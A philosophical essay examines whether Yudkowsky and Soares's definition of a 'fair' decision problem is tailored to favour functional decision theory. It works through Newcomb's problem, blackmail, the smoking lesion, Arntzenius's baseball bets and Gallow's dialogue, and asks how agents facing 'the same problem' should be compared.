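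### The 2017 definition

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand".

The definition requires accurate beliefs for a sensible reason, although Schwarz put two question marks after the word "accurate" when he quoted a draft of it. Suppose an agent believes that the predictor is reliable, but he actually fills box B by tossing a fair coin. One-boxers then average $500,000 and two-boxers average $501,000. A follower of FDT takes one box and does $1,000 worse than a follower of CDT, but the fault lies in her belief about the predictor. Without the accuracy requirement, the definition would count this problem as fair, because the payoffs depend only on which boxes people take.

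The requirement that the outcome depend only on behaviour excludes rewards and punishments for holding a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who scans the brain of Carl, a follower of CDT, and punishes him for following it, which they agree would be unfair. For the same reason, they can set aside Schwarz's example of an enemy of FDT, although Schwarz is right that an engineer who expected such an enemy would be wise not to build an agent that follows FDT. MacAskill's 2019 essay *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives another example, a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake.

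MacAskill's example is partly a reply to the argument about the beloved daughter. He says that the theory he would want his child to follow depends on what the world is like. A defender of FDT can use the definition to classify burning people for their decision theory as unfair, and so protect the claim that FDT wins in every fair problem, but a parent in that world would still hope that her daughter followed a different theory.

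The words "in the dilemma at hand" exclude rewards for behaviour in some other problem. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone he predicts would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A follower of FDT would take one box there, so she gets nothing. Now suppose she actually faces Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time, and knows that a perfect mind reader will give her another $1,000,000 if he predicts she will take both boxes. Taking both is then worth $101,000 + $1,000,000 = $1,101,000 on average, while taking box B alone is worth $900,000, so she takes both. She misses the prize only when it depends on what she would do in a version of Newcomb's problem that doesn't include it.

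"Behaviour" also has to include things the agent would do but never does. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who can run a program that will publish a damaging secret, costing him and his victim $1,000,000 each, unless she pays him $1,000. He predicts her perfectly, and he runs the program only if he predicts that she will pay. Followers of CDT and EDT would pay, so he blackmails them and they each lose $1,000. A follower of FDT would refuse, so he doesn't blackmail her, and she loses nothing even though she never actually refuses.

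This goes beyond what Yudkowsky allowed in 2010, when the payoff could depend only on decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point. Someone who is never blackmailed never has to decide whether to pay. The draft that Schwarz refereed made the change explicit by mentioning counterfactual as well as actual behaviour. The 2017 paper uses only the word "behavior", but it presents the blackmail case as a success for FDT just after defining fairness, so the broader meaning is presumably intended. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that their preferred version of FDT chooses a policy, not a single act.

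### A formal version

Policy-based fairness makes this broader meaning precise. Let π be an agent's policy and let *e* be the environment, which covers everything about the set-up apart from the agent herself. A problem is fair if there is a single function *f* such that, for every agent,

payoff = *f*(π, *e*).

In a fair problem, two agents with the same policy in the same environment must get the same payoff, however they reason. If the payoff depends on chance, *f* gives a probability for each possible payoff, and these probabilities must be the same for both agents. The idea comes from Yudkowsky, who describes a fixed mapping, the same for all agents, from kinds of decision to outcomes.

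In Newcomb's problem the agent sees the same thing whatever is in box B, so there are just two policies to consider. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time about everyone, all agents with the same policy have the same chance of each payoff, so the problem counts as fair.

In a variant of the same game, the predictor also scans each agent's brain and fines her $50,000 if she follows CDT. The table gives the average payoffs for four agents. One chooses whichever option comes first alphabetically, so she takes "B alone" over "both".

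| Agent | Her policy | Newcomb's problem | With the fine for following CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower of FDT | B alone | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Alphabetical chooser | B alone | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Follower of CDT | Both | $101,000 | $51,000 |
| Someone who always takes everything on offer | Both | $101,000 | $101,000 |

Without the fine, agents with the same policy do equally well. The fine gives different payoffs to the two agents who take both boxes, although their policies are identical. No function of policy and environment can produce the payoffs in the last column, so the version with the fine is unfair.

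Newcomb's problem counts as fair only if the predictor is equally accurate about people who reason in different ways. Yudkowsky points out that Nozick's original version fails this test, because a footnote specifies that the predictor leaves box B empty if he forecasts that the agent will decide by tossing a coin. Someone who takes only B because of a coin toss therefore does worse than someone who takes only B after thinking about it. Yudkowsky drops this rule and assumes that the predictor can forecast coin tosses too.

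Newcomb's problem is also unfair if the predictor relies on a trait that is only correlated with one-boxing. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) discusses a case where almost all blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor judges only by eye colour. If he expects brown-eyed people to take one box, a brown-eyed two-boxer will find the million and a blue-eyed two-boxer won't, so the problem is unfair. A problem that uses Wells's scan for the neural property E is also unfair if some one-boxers have E and others lack it. Newcomb's problem is fair in its cleanest form, where the predictor's mistakes are random and unrelated to the agent's other traits.

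The smoking lesion problem is more awkward for defenders of FDT. Two people who both smoke will have very different prospects if only one of them has the lesion. Yudkowsky said much the same in 2010 about the gum example, in which people who make the same choice don't all do equally well. But in 2017 he and Soares used the smoking lesion problem as a leading example of FDT outperforming EDT, and if the problem is unfair, that result shouldn't count.

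A defender can treat the lesion as part of the environment. Everyone then has the same chance of having it, whatever their policy. Smoking doesn't change the risk of cancer and is worth $1,000 to the agent, so the problem passes the fairness test and FDT does better than EDT. But the formula doesn't specify whether a lesion belongs to the agent or to her surroundings, so someone has to settle that before applying the test.

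### Does the predictor punish rational agents?

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this account of fairness when they reply that the predictor "punishes two-boxers" and not rational agents. They think that even if an agent has no say in which decision procedure she has, it doesn't follow that she has no say in what she does. She gets the million if she predictably takes one box, whatever her reasons.

This is a good reply to anyone who compares Newcomb's problem to the scan of Carl's brain, because Newcomb's problem does not single out CDT. A follower of CDT gets exactly what any other two-boxer gets, and she would do as well as any one-boxer if she predictably took one box.

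The reply that the predictor responds only to predicted choices, not to decision theories, is less effective against Gibbard and Harper's charge that he rewards predicted irrationality. He can do that without knowing what anyone thinks about decision theory. If taking both boxes is the rational choice, penalizing two-boxers in effect penalizes rational agents, just as a rule against beards in effect targets men without mentioning them. The reply therefore succeeds only if rationality does not require two-boxing. A causalist can also agree that she controls how many boxes she takes, but she denies that she has any control over the prediction, which determines whether she gets the million.

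### How much do they claim?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT "does appear to be superior" to CDT and EDT in fair problems, but they don't claim to have proved it. They also mention technical obstacles to formalizing fairness, including a game that punishes an agent for acting like a copy of herself. In their conclusion, they say they don't yet know whether FDT is optimal, or even how to define optimality formally.

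In 2010, Yudkowsky claimed that a follower of CDT who expects to face decision-determined problems, and who doesn't value CDT for its own sake, will wish she had a different way of deciding. He wrote that he could not claim to have shown that CDT is irrational. A causalist could accept his claim and still take both boxes.

The 2017 paper is less cautious at the end of the section that defines fairness, where it claims that an agent who reasons as FDT recommends has "the optimal predisposition for whatever fair dilemma she encounters". MacAskill calls it a weak argument to say that FDT does best in a class of problems without being able to define the class or say why it is interesting. Policy-based fairness largely supplies the definition, but it doesn't explain why a causalist should care about a class in which an agent who always picks the best policy is bound to do at least as well as anyone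 else.

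## Whether the definition is tailored to FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair when its outcome depends only on what the agent does. In his referee report, Schwarz asked what kind of dependence they meant. The definition is incomplete without an answer, because CDT, EDT and FDT differ over which kind matters to a choice. A follower of any of the three can complete the definition with the kind her theory uses, and she will then find that her theory does best in fair problems.

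### Three readings of "depends"

Schwarz's question offers two options, evidential and subjunctive dependence. By "subjunctive" he means what would happen if the agent acted differently, which causalists and followers of FDT both care about. But they disagree about what would happen, so there are three readings of dependence. Suppose box B is in fact empty. Schwarz thinks the natural answer is that an agent who took only that box would get nothing. He takes Yudkowsky and Soares to hold that she would find a million in it, and he grants that English also allows this answer if the predictor is very reliable.

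On the causal reading, we ask what the agent's act causes. Her payoff in Newcomb's problem depends partly on which boxes she takes and partly on whether box B is full, which she cannot control. A causalist will therefore call the problem unfair, and Schwarz expects her to say the same of every other case in which FDT supposedly outperforms CDT. The imaginary dialogue *Why one-box?* explains that a two-boxer can agree that one-boxers win, but she credits a decision only with the winnings it causes. When she calls Newcomb's problem unfair, she means that the agents who win more did not make the decision that causes greater winnings.

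Taken literally, though, the causal reading excludes far too many decision problems. Whether carrying an umbrella is worthwhile depends on the weather, which nobody controls. If we kept only problems in which the act alone settles the outcome, all three theories would recommend the act with the best outcome, so none could outperform another. A causalist needs a weaker requirement, such as Wells's equal opportunity condition, which allows outside influences as long as they give no agent an advantage. FDT can do worse than CDT under that condition. For example, among agents who see two full transparent boxes, a follower of CDT leaves with $1,001,000 and a follower of FDT with $1,000,000.

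On the evidential reading, an outcome depends on an act if learning of the act changes how likely the outcome is. Newcomb's problem is then fair, because one-boxing is strong evidence that box B is full. Followers of EDT and FDT both take one box and do equally well, far ahead of followers of CDT. But EDT does better than FDT in the case of the termite letter, which is sent by a predictor who never errs. Recipients who pay all have sound houses and lose $1,000, while those who refuse all have termites and lose $1,000,000. Whether a recipient has termites therefore depends, in the evidential sense, on whether she pays. On this reading, the comparison between recipients who pay, as EDT recommends, and those who refuse, as FDT recommends, is fair, and followers of EDT come out $999,000 ahead. Schwarz predicts that evidentialists will say this is the right standard.

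FDT says an outcome depends on an act if the outcome would be different had the agent's decision function given a different output. Newcomb's problem is fair if the predictor works from a model of the agent's reasoning, because his forecast then varies with that output. Whether a house has termites doesn't vary with it. A follower of FDT will therefore reject the comparison between recipients of the letter, since it credits paying for houses that were sound anyway. She compares all homeowners instead, and among them those who would refuse to pay do better.

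| What "depends" means | Is Newcomb's problem fair? | Which theory does best in fair problems? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal dependence | No, because the agent can't affect what is in box B | CDT |
| Evidential dependence | Yes | EDT |
| Subjunctive dependence, in FDT's sense | Yes, if the forecast comes from a model of the agent's reasoning | FDT |

A defender of FDT therefore can't use its record in fair problems to show that its relation of dependence is the right one, because she needs that relation to decide which results count. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the causalist's appeal to dominance because every theory has its own notion of dominance, but judging by the table, the same is true of fairness.

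Yudkowsky and Soares, following Gibbard and Harper, turn Newcomb's problem into a version of the smoking lesion problem just by renaming the parts. A full box becomes survival, an empty box becomes death, and taking both boxes becomes smoking. If we keep the 90 percent figure and the same payoffs, people who refrain average $900,000 and smokers average $101,000, the same as one-boxers and two-boxers respectively. FDT nevertheless recommends one-boxing in the first problem and smoking in the second. An evidentialist may ask why these averages are a reason to take one box but not to refrain from smoking. A follower of FDT can answer that the forecast depends on her decision function and the cancer doesn't, but she can't learn that from the averages.

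### How clear is FDT's reading?

It is also hard to say when FDT's relation holds. To apply it, we have to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output that it does not give. Schwarz points out that mathematicians let anything follow from a false supposition of this kind, which is how they prove things by contradiction. By that reasoning, if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares need a way to suppose the falsehood without such consequences, and they don't have one yet.

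In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about whether two processes compute the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If people there read the sign as we do, their calculator gives the negative of the right answer, so it computes a different function from ours. If they use the sign to mark positive numbers, it computes the same function in a different notation. MacAskill thinks that which function it computes depends only on how we interpret the symbols, and that the same is true of a predictor who simulates the agent. If he is right, there is also no fact about whether Newcomb's problem is fair on FDT's reading of fairness.

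This objection seems too strong as it stands. We can usually tell what a calculator computes from how people use it, and a predictor uses his simulation to forecast which boxes someone will take. But MacAskill also mentions predictors who don't simulate anyone, such as one who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. FDT's reading needs a boundary between this predictor and one with an accurate model of the agent, and FDT's defenders have not said where it lies.

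### Unbeatable by construction

Policy-based fairness seems to avoid Schwarz's question because we can state it without the word "depends". It only requires that agents with the same policy in the same environment do equally well. A causalist can check whether a problem meets this requirement without adopting FDT, and she can agree that Newcomb's problem meets it when the predictor is equally accurate about everyone.

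However, the proof that the right sort of agent always wins in this class is very short.

1. In a fair problem, every agent's payoff is *f*(π, *e*), where π is her policy and *e* is the environment. (If chance is involved, let *f* be the average payoff.)
2. Keep *e* fixed, and let π* be a policy for which *f*(π, *e*) is as high as possible.
3. Any other agent has some policy π, and *f*(π, *e*) is at most *f*(π*, *e*).
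4. So nobody does better than an agent whose policy is π*.

This proof amounts to the observation that no number on a list is greater than the largest one, and nothing in it concerns predictors, reasoning or rationality. If FDT is the theory that tells an agent to adopt π*, then its followers trivially do at least as well as anyone else in fair problems.

The proof also requires us to keep the environment fixed, and that brings back the question of dependence. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of FDT takes *e* to include the predictor's method and his accuracy, but not his forecast. The best policy is then to take one box, for an average of $900,000. A causalist will say that by the time the agent chooses, the environment also includes whatever is in box B. The payoff is still a function of policy and environment, so the problem still passes the test. But one-boxers and two-boxers are now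 mostly in different environments:

| Environment | Payoff for taking B alone | Payoff for taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor is 90 percent accurate, contents of B not fixed | $900,000 on average | $101,000 on average |
| Box B is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Box B is empty | $0 | $1,000 |

If we keep the contents of the box fixed, two-boxing is the best policy in both environments, and the same four steps prove that nobody can do better than a follower of CDT. A defender of FDT may object that the contents don't belong in *e*, because they depend on the agent. The causalist agrees that the contents depended on what the agent was like when the predictor studied her, but denies that they depend on what she chooses now, so the two sides are back at Schwarz's question.

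Anyone can make a theory unbeatable by defining a problem as fair when people who choose an option get, on average, exactly the value the theory assigns to it. Nobody can then do better in a fair problem than someone who follows the theory. Under CDT's rule for valuing options, the fair problems include the single choices that meet Wells's condition, which is why CDT can't be beaten in them. Under EDT's rule, they include any single choice in which the agent's conditional probabilities match the actual frequencies, including Newcomb's problem.

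A similar trick works even for alphabetical decision theory, which picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet. We just have to call a problem fair when its options, in alphabetical order, run from best to worst. If the options are an apple worth $10, a banana worth $5 and a cherry worth $1, the theory picks the apple, and no other theory can do better.

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues that there is no well-defined fact about which decision theory is better, and that debating this is like debating which programming language is best. Someone does have to say what "better" means before comparing theories, but that doesn't make all the answers equally good. The alphabetical class is absurd because it contains almost none of the choices people face, and because nobody would have thought of it except to make alphabetical decision theory win. The causal and policy-based classes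 both contain many ordinary choices, and people on each side can explain why they find their own class important.

In the comments below his review, Schwarz says he prefers to test the theories by putting followers of each into many decision problems and seeing who does better, ignoring how they got there. Selfish followers of CDT generally do better on this test than selfish followers of FDT, because FDT gets no credit for keeping its followers out of bad situations. Schwarz admits that he can't prove his test is the more adequate one. A commenter on *Why one-box?* complains that causalists themselves beg the question by giving causal connections a special role at all. That seems right if a causalist presents her class of problems as neutral, but not if she only wants to explain why she takes both boxes.

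### MacAskill's complaints

The formula for policy-based fairness answers much of MacAskill's complaint that the class of fair problems is undefined, at least for agents described only by their policies. A fair class is harder to define for actual computer programs, which have limited time to decide and may face predictors that are also programs. In the online discussion *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a Fair Problem*, one participant says they cannot define any class of fair problems for "plain old programs", though another replies that some formal notions of fairness cover the case under discussion.

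MacAskill thinks that even with a satisfactory definition, it begs the question to say that FDT is superior in the classic cases. Followers of each theory already believe that the act their theory recommends has the highest expected utility. A causalist who thinks box B is as likely to be full as empty values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. Someone who tells her that one-boxers get more expected utility is just telling her to use different probabilities, and they disagree about which probabilities to use.

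This objection works well against the claim that FDT's followers get more *expected* utility, but less well against the claim that they get more money on average. Counting the money people leave with doesn't require a decision theory, and causalists agree with everyone else about the totals. They dispute the inference from these totals that one-boxers chose better. Yudkowsky and Soares make both kinds of claim, so only part of their case begs the question in MacAskill's sense.

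### What can be said for the restriction

The restriction has a sensible purpose, which is to exclude advantages that nobody could get by choosing well. Yudkowsky's *Fair problem class* gives another alphabetical example, in which an agent gets $10 only if she chooses X over Y because X comes first in the alphabet. An agent who chooses X because she wants the money gets nothing. Neither letter would get her the money, so her failure to get it is no evidence that she chooses badly.

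An agent's choices can still make a difference in some unfair problems. If a predictor fines followers of CDT $50,000, they can still choose well or badly between the boxes, but no choice of boxes can remove the fine. The fairness restriction stops us from counting the fine against their theory. A causalist can fully accept this purpose, but she will add that the agent's choice can't now put a million dollars in box B either, so we shouldn't count the missing million against a two-boxer. The defence therefore explains why we need some restriction, but not why we should draw the line where FDT's defenders do.

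Defenders of FDT can also reply that they did not draw the line between fair and unfair problems case by case. Yudkowsky stated the basic idea in 2008, long before the paper on FDT, and it is a general rule about choices that anyone can apply to a new problem. The rule also protects other theories. Yudkowsky and Soares refuse to count it against CDT when someone punishes people for following CDT, although FDT would do better there.

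Yudkowsky and Soares even give up a case that they had used in FDT's favour, the smoking lesion problem. In it, a follower of EDT refrains from smoking because she believes that smokers are more likely to have the lesion. But if the people around her also follow EDT, none of them smoke, so there is no such correlation. Her belief can be accurate only if they decide in some other way, and the problem requires that she not know this. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the problem is unfair to EDT and recommend that philosophers abandon it, which someone choosing problems just to make FDT look good would not have done.

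Still, the definition of a fair problem has changed in a way that is convenient for FDT. Between 2010 and 2017 it widened to include problems that depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. This admitted the blackmail case, where FDT does better than both of its rivals. The change is natural for someone who already thinks that agents should choose policies, since a policy covers those situations too, but it gives others no such reason to accept it.

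A claim is not faulty just because it is true by construction. For example, if people repeatedly face bets at known odds, nobody can expect a higher average payoff than someone who always takes the bet with the highest expected value. This follows from the definition of expected value, but it is still useful because we often face such bets and care how they turn out. A defender of FDT could likewise admit that the four-step proof is trivial and say that what matters is the class of problems it applies to.

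Schwarz partly accepts this. He thinks that Newcomb's problem practically never arises in a world like ours, but that situations with the structure of blackmail arguably come up a lot. However, he doesn't think we need FDT to deal with them. Suppose Donald has committed an indiscretion and is so proud that he would rather be ruined along with his blackmailer than pay her. He can refuse to pay while following CDT, and a blackmailer who knows what he is like will leave him alone. If Schwarz were designing an agent to succeed, he would make it follow CDT and care about what happens to others.

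A defender of FDT can reply that this changes what Donald wants, whereas the performance argument compares agents who want the same things. That reply is fair if the question is which theory best serves a given set of aims. But people with suitable feelings can get many of the same benefits without following FDT, which weakens the suggestion that the policy-based class matters because of its practical importance.

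### Which charge of circularity survives?

Critics might object that a premise of the performance argument is true by definition, that the argument's defenders chose the definition to suit FDT, or that the argument begs the question. Some of these objections are stronger than others.

The claim that FDT's followers always do at least as well as anyone else in fair problems is not quite true by definition. The four-step proof is about an agent who *has* the best policy, while a follower of FDT has only a procedure for looking for it. She has to work out what depends on her decision function, and she may fail. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows this difference for a formal version of updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, in an idealized setting where agents decide by searching for proofs. The agent provably does at least as well as any given rival, but only in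 problems that can be proved fair, and only if its proof system is strong enough to establish what the rival would do and what the rival would get. So claims about real procedures still need proof, even if the claim about ideal ones is trivial.

The charge of tailoring is partly right. Yudkowsky and Soares use a general rule, and they sometimes apply it against their own interests. But they took the rule from the same view of choice that led to FDT, and the obvious alternatives favour other theories. A causalist is therefore entitled to give FDT's victories little weight until she hears a reason for using this class of problems that doesn't depend on that view.

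Begging the question is the most serious of the three charges, but it applies at a different point in the argument than critics usually claim. If "depends" means FDT's subjunctive dependence, a causalist can't agree that Newcomb's problem is fair without first giving up her view, so premise 1 begs the question against her. If a defender uses policy-based fairness instead, the causalist can grant that the problem is fair. She can also grant that agents with the best policies do best in it, because this doesn't commit her to any view about what someone should choose once the boxes are in front of them.

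But she then has no reason to accept premise 2, that the theory whose followers do best in fair problems is the correct one. Schwarz rejects the thought behind it, saying that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to which choice in it is right. A defender who answers that a rational choice is one that belongs to the best policy has only stated the view he was supposed to argue for.

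## When two agents face the same problem

Before we can compare two agents' winnings, we have to decide whether they faced the same problem. Schwarz, writing about Ahmed's book, imagines hosting a dinner for decision theorists. Guests with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, and guests with a record of endorsing EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT guests eat better, but that is no evidence for CDT. Schwarz doesn't think we learn anything about who chose well by comparing guests whose choices count as the same only if we leave out what is on the menus.

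A defender of FDT can agree with Schwarz about this dinner. Two guests who would order the same dishes from any menu may get different menus because of their records, so the dinner fails the policy-based fairness test. The two sides disagree if the host instead gives the good menu only to guests he predicts would skip dessert if they had that menu. A defender of FDT will say that all the guests face the same problem, and that those who would skip dessert handle it best. On Schwarz's view, a guest with the good menu faces a different problem from a guest with the bad one, and the guest with the good menu should order dessert if she wants it.

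### Three ways to group agents

For Ahmed, two agents face the same problem only if they know the same things when they choose. Schwarz requires every relevant fact outside their control to be the same, which in Newcomb's problem includes what is in box B. FDT's defenders go by the description of the problem given before anyone observes anything, so someone who sees a full box faces the same problem as someone who sees an empty one. Schwarz thinks this idea motivates FDT, though he isn't sure how its defenders would group agents in general.

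Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers face the opaque boxes, and the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares use. Nobody can see into box B, so everybody has the same information and has heard the same description. Ahmed and the defender of FDT therefore put all 2,000 people in one group. The one-boxers average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and the two-boxers average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

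Schwarz would group the same people by what is in the box. The box is full for 990 one-boxers and 10 two-boxers, and empty for 10 one-boxers and 990 two-boxers. Within each group, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers.

When the boxes are transparent, Ahmed switches to Schwarz's way of grouping the agents. Agents who see a million in box B have different information from agents who don't, so both philosophers now consider the two groups separately. Suppose 1,000 agents follow the policy FDT recommends, "B alone if it is full, both if it is empty", and 1,000 others would take both boxes whatever they saw. Among the agents who see the million, those who follow FDT get $1,000,000 and the others get $1,001,000. All the agents who see that B is empty take both boxes and get $1,000. But if we group the agents by the description they heard before seeing anything, the FDT policy averages 0.99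 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, and the policy of taking both averages $11,000.

| Agents face the same problem if they share | Opaque boxes | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The same information when they choose | One-boxers lead, $990,000 to $11,000 | Two-boxers lead by $1,000 if B is full |
| The same facts outside their causal control | Two-boxers lead by $1,000, whether B is full or empty | Two-boxers lead by $1,000 if B is full |
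| The same description before they observe anything | One-boxers lead, $990,000 to $11,000 | FDT's policy leads, $990,010 to $11,000 |

A follower of EDT takes one box when the boxes are opaque and both when they are transparent, so nobody beats her in the first row. Nobody beats a follower of CDT in the second row or a follower of FDT in the third. The three readings of "depends" produced the same pattern. Isaacs and Levinstein expect this, because they think any sensible decision theory will be optimal in its own sense of the word.

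Measuring an agent by her average payoff over repeated encounters with the dilemma, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, doesn't help. If each repetition starts with the agent in front of two full boxes, a follower of CDT does better every time. FDT does better only if each repetition starts earlier, before the predictor decides whether to fill the box.

Evidentialists also need to say where a problem begins. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* is a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes two. Chloe reminds Erica of an earlier game with transparent boxes. Both women found the left box empty, while a third player, Fred, saw a million dollars in his, took only that box and left richer than Erica. Chloe asks why Erica doesn't admire Fred if riches are evidence of rationality. Erica answers that she and Fred faced different choices, because two people face the same choice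 only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. By this standard, she can compare herself with Chloe but not with Fred.

Erica's standard has some merit, since an agent can act only on what she knows. But the causalist's advice doesn't require her to know what is in box B, because taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking only box B, whatever it contains. It also isn't clear why Erica and Chloe's ignorance of what is in the box should mean that they faced the same choice, when only one of them could have gotten a million dollars.

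We can't avoid the question by refusing to divide people into groups. Schwarz gives the example of someone who argues that you should fly first class because everyone who does so is rich, while most people in economy are comparatively poor. Travellers usually know how much money they have, so an evidentialist can limit the comparison to those with similar bank balances, among whom the first-class ticket just costs more. A causalist can hold wealth fixed because buying a ticket doesn't make anyone rich. A defender of FDT who used only the description "a traveller picks a ticket" would be comparing rich travellers with poor ones. She has to add that wealth doesn't depend on an agent's decision function, whereas the predictor's forecast does. So her way of grouping people also relies on the relation of dependence that her opponents reject.

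### Betting on the Yankees and the Red Sox

Evidentialists might hope that their followers at least end up richer in practice, whatever the right way to group people. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, gives a case where they don't. The Yankees win 90 percent of their games against the Red Sox. Before each game, Mary has to make one of two bets:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
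| Bet on the Yankees | Gain $1 | Lose $2 | 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | Lose $1 | Gain $2 | 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70 |

With only this information, everyone would bet on the Yankees. But just before Mary bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet, though not which team will win.

If Mary follows EDT, the announcement changes her mind. If she hears that she will win, a bet on the Yankees would gain her $1 and a bet on the Red Sox $2, so she bets on the Red Sox. If she hears that she will lose, a bet on the Yankees would cost her $2 and a bet on the Red Sox $1, so she again bets on the Red Sox. She therefore bets on the Red Sox before every game and loses an average of 70 cents per bet. Arntzenius points out that she would do much better by ignoring the predictor, but she can't do that while following EDT.

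A follower of CDT reasons that his bet has no effect on the game. He still thinks the Yankees are 90 percent likely to win, so he bets on them every time and gains an average of 70 cents a bet. Arntzenius has to assume that the man has no opinion about which bet he will make. If he knew he was going to bet on the Yankees and then heard that he would lose, he could infer that the Red Sox would win, and CDT would tell him to switch.

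A follower of FDT should also bet on the Yankees, because the result of the game doesn't depend on her decision function. She can't do better with a policy of backing one team when she hears that she will win and the other when she hears that she will lose. For any such policy, there is a result of the game for which neither prediction would be true.

According to Schwarz, Ahmed replies that Mary's losses aren't foreseeable in the relevant sense. He thinks we should ask what an agent can foresee from the evidence she has when she chooses. Once Mary has heard that she will win, she can foresee that she will win, and the Red Sox bet pays more. Ahmed says the same about transparent boxes, where someone who sees no million can't foresee getting one, whatever she does.

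If we group the bets by what each bettor has just heard, as Ahmed would, Mary does well:

| | After hearing "you will win" | After hearing "you will lose" |
|---|---|---|
| Follower of EDT, who bets on the Red Sox | Gains $2 (10 percent of games) | Loses $1 (90 percent of games) |
| Follower of CDT, who bets on the Yankees | Gains $1 (90 percent of games) | Loses $2 (10 percent of games) |

Mary is $1 better off than the causalist after either announcement, but she loses money overall because she hears bad news nine times in ten, while he hears it one time in ten. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem defends herself by pointing to the same kind of advantage. She gets more than a one-boxer whose opaque box has the same contents, but hers is usually empty.

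Ahmed can explain why he accepts this defence from Mary but not from the two-boxer. Mary knows which group she is in when she bets, and the two-boxer doesn't. He applies the same rule to both cases, so he isn't making an exception for EDT. But the explanation will satisfy only someone who already thinks an agent's information determines which problem she faces.

Schwarz accepts that Mary doesn't foreseeably do worse in Ahmed's technical sense, but he asks why we should judge a decision rule by that sense. Ahmed in effect judges rules by their expected payoff at the time of the decision, calculated from the probability of each outcome conditional on the act. EDT is the rule of maximizing exactly this quantity, so the performance argument for EDT then assumes EDT. The original argument seemed to avoid this assumption because it relied only on the observation that one-boxers get richer over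 repeated plays of Newcomb's problem. But followers of CDT get richer over repeated baseball bets, so evidentialists can't appeal to the observed record in the first case and dismiss it in the second.

In *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, Ahmed and Price (2011) also argue that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages over "an inappropriate population of acts". If the example is incoherent, we can dismiss it without appealing to EDT. The objection about the population is another disagreement about which bets belong together. Isaacs and Levinstein, who reject EDT, aren't fully satisfied with the example either. They find it odd that someone should predict whether a bet will win, and that the argument applies only to long-run tendencies.

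### Do performance arguments always beg the question?

Schwarz concludes that performance arguments in the debate between decision rules "always beg the question", including those for his own side. He thinks rationality is about doing the best one can in one's situation, but he has no neutral defence of his way of grouping agents, and he thinks Ahmed and the defenders of FDT have none for theirs.

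This seems right for the boxes and the baseball bets, but it may not always hold. Isaacs and Levinstein think they have a case where EDT fails by its defenders' own standard. In it, John can pay $1 to make any later light flash red, but this doesn't protect him from torture.

Even here, an evidentialist can get a result that favours her by counting the moments at which someone sees a red light instead of counting people. Among people who don't pay, 90 percent of these moments belong to someone the captors will torture, compared with about 87 percent among people who pay. Isaacs and Levinstein notice this and reply that payers improve the ratio only by giving themselves extra red lights, which makes each one weaker evidence of torture. They compare this to paying a migraine-prediction company to send false warnings as well, which makes each warning less worrying but doesn't reduce the number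 of migraines.

The example supports Schwarz's claim in one way, since a determined evidentialist can still choose a count that suits her. But few people would think that John should care about torture per red light instead of whether he will be tortured. Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that the best way to criticize a sensible decision theory is to make its standard of success look foolish. Such an argument relies on our judgement about what is worth counting, so it can persuade people without proving anything to a committed opponent. It also works only case by case. John's story makes one way of counting look foolish, but it doesn't settle how to group people in Newcomb's problem, where FDT, too, recommends one-boxing.

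### Wealth received and wealth created

A causalist could respond by denying that rational choice has any connection with doing well. Chloe, the two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue, finds that too drastic and looks for a connection that doesn't give people credit for money they would have had anyway.

She starts, like Wells, from the idea that a fair comparison equalizes opportunities. Let K range over the ways things might be that the agent can't control, and let u(A, K) be what act A pays in each. Chloe then defines

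CER(A | B) = Σ P(K | B) × u(A, K).

This "Chloe-expected return" is the average payoff of doing A in the long run that a person who does B should expect to face. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time, it has four values:

| | In a one-boxer's long run | In a two-boxer's long run |
|---|---|---|
| Taking B alone | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Taking both | $901,000 | $101,000 |

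Erica compares what each person gets in her own long run, $900,000 versus $101,000. Chloe thinks we should compare the acts within one column, where taking both always gets $1,000 more. She first proposes that an act is irrational if the alternative would have done better in that act's own long run, that is, if CER(not-A | A) > CER(A | A).

Erica defeats Chloe's proposal with a game in which a player opens one of two doors, one black and one white. A predictor who is right 80 percent of the time puts $100 behind whichever door he thinks the player won't open. Whichever door she opens, she averages $20 in the long run, and the other door would have averaged $80 in those same games. The proposal therefore rules out both doors, although the player has to open one of them.

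Chloe next tries evaluating strategies of opening each door with a certain probability. If she is equally likely to open either, the money is behind each door half the time, and no other strategy seems to improve on hers. But the predictor foresees which door she ends up opening, so she still averages $20. She has to imagine that she is unpredictable to arrive at the $50 she first calculated. According to Gallow, when there are only two options, this proposal gives the same verdicts as a theory Arntzenius endorses.

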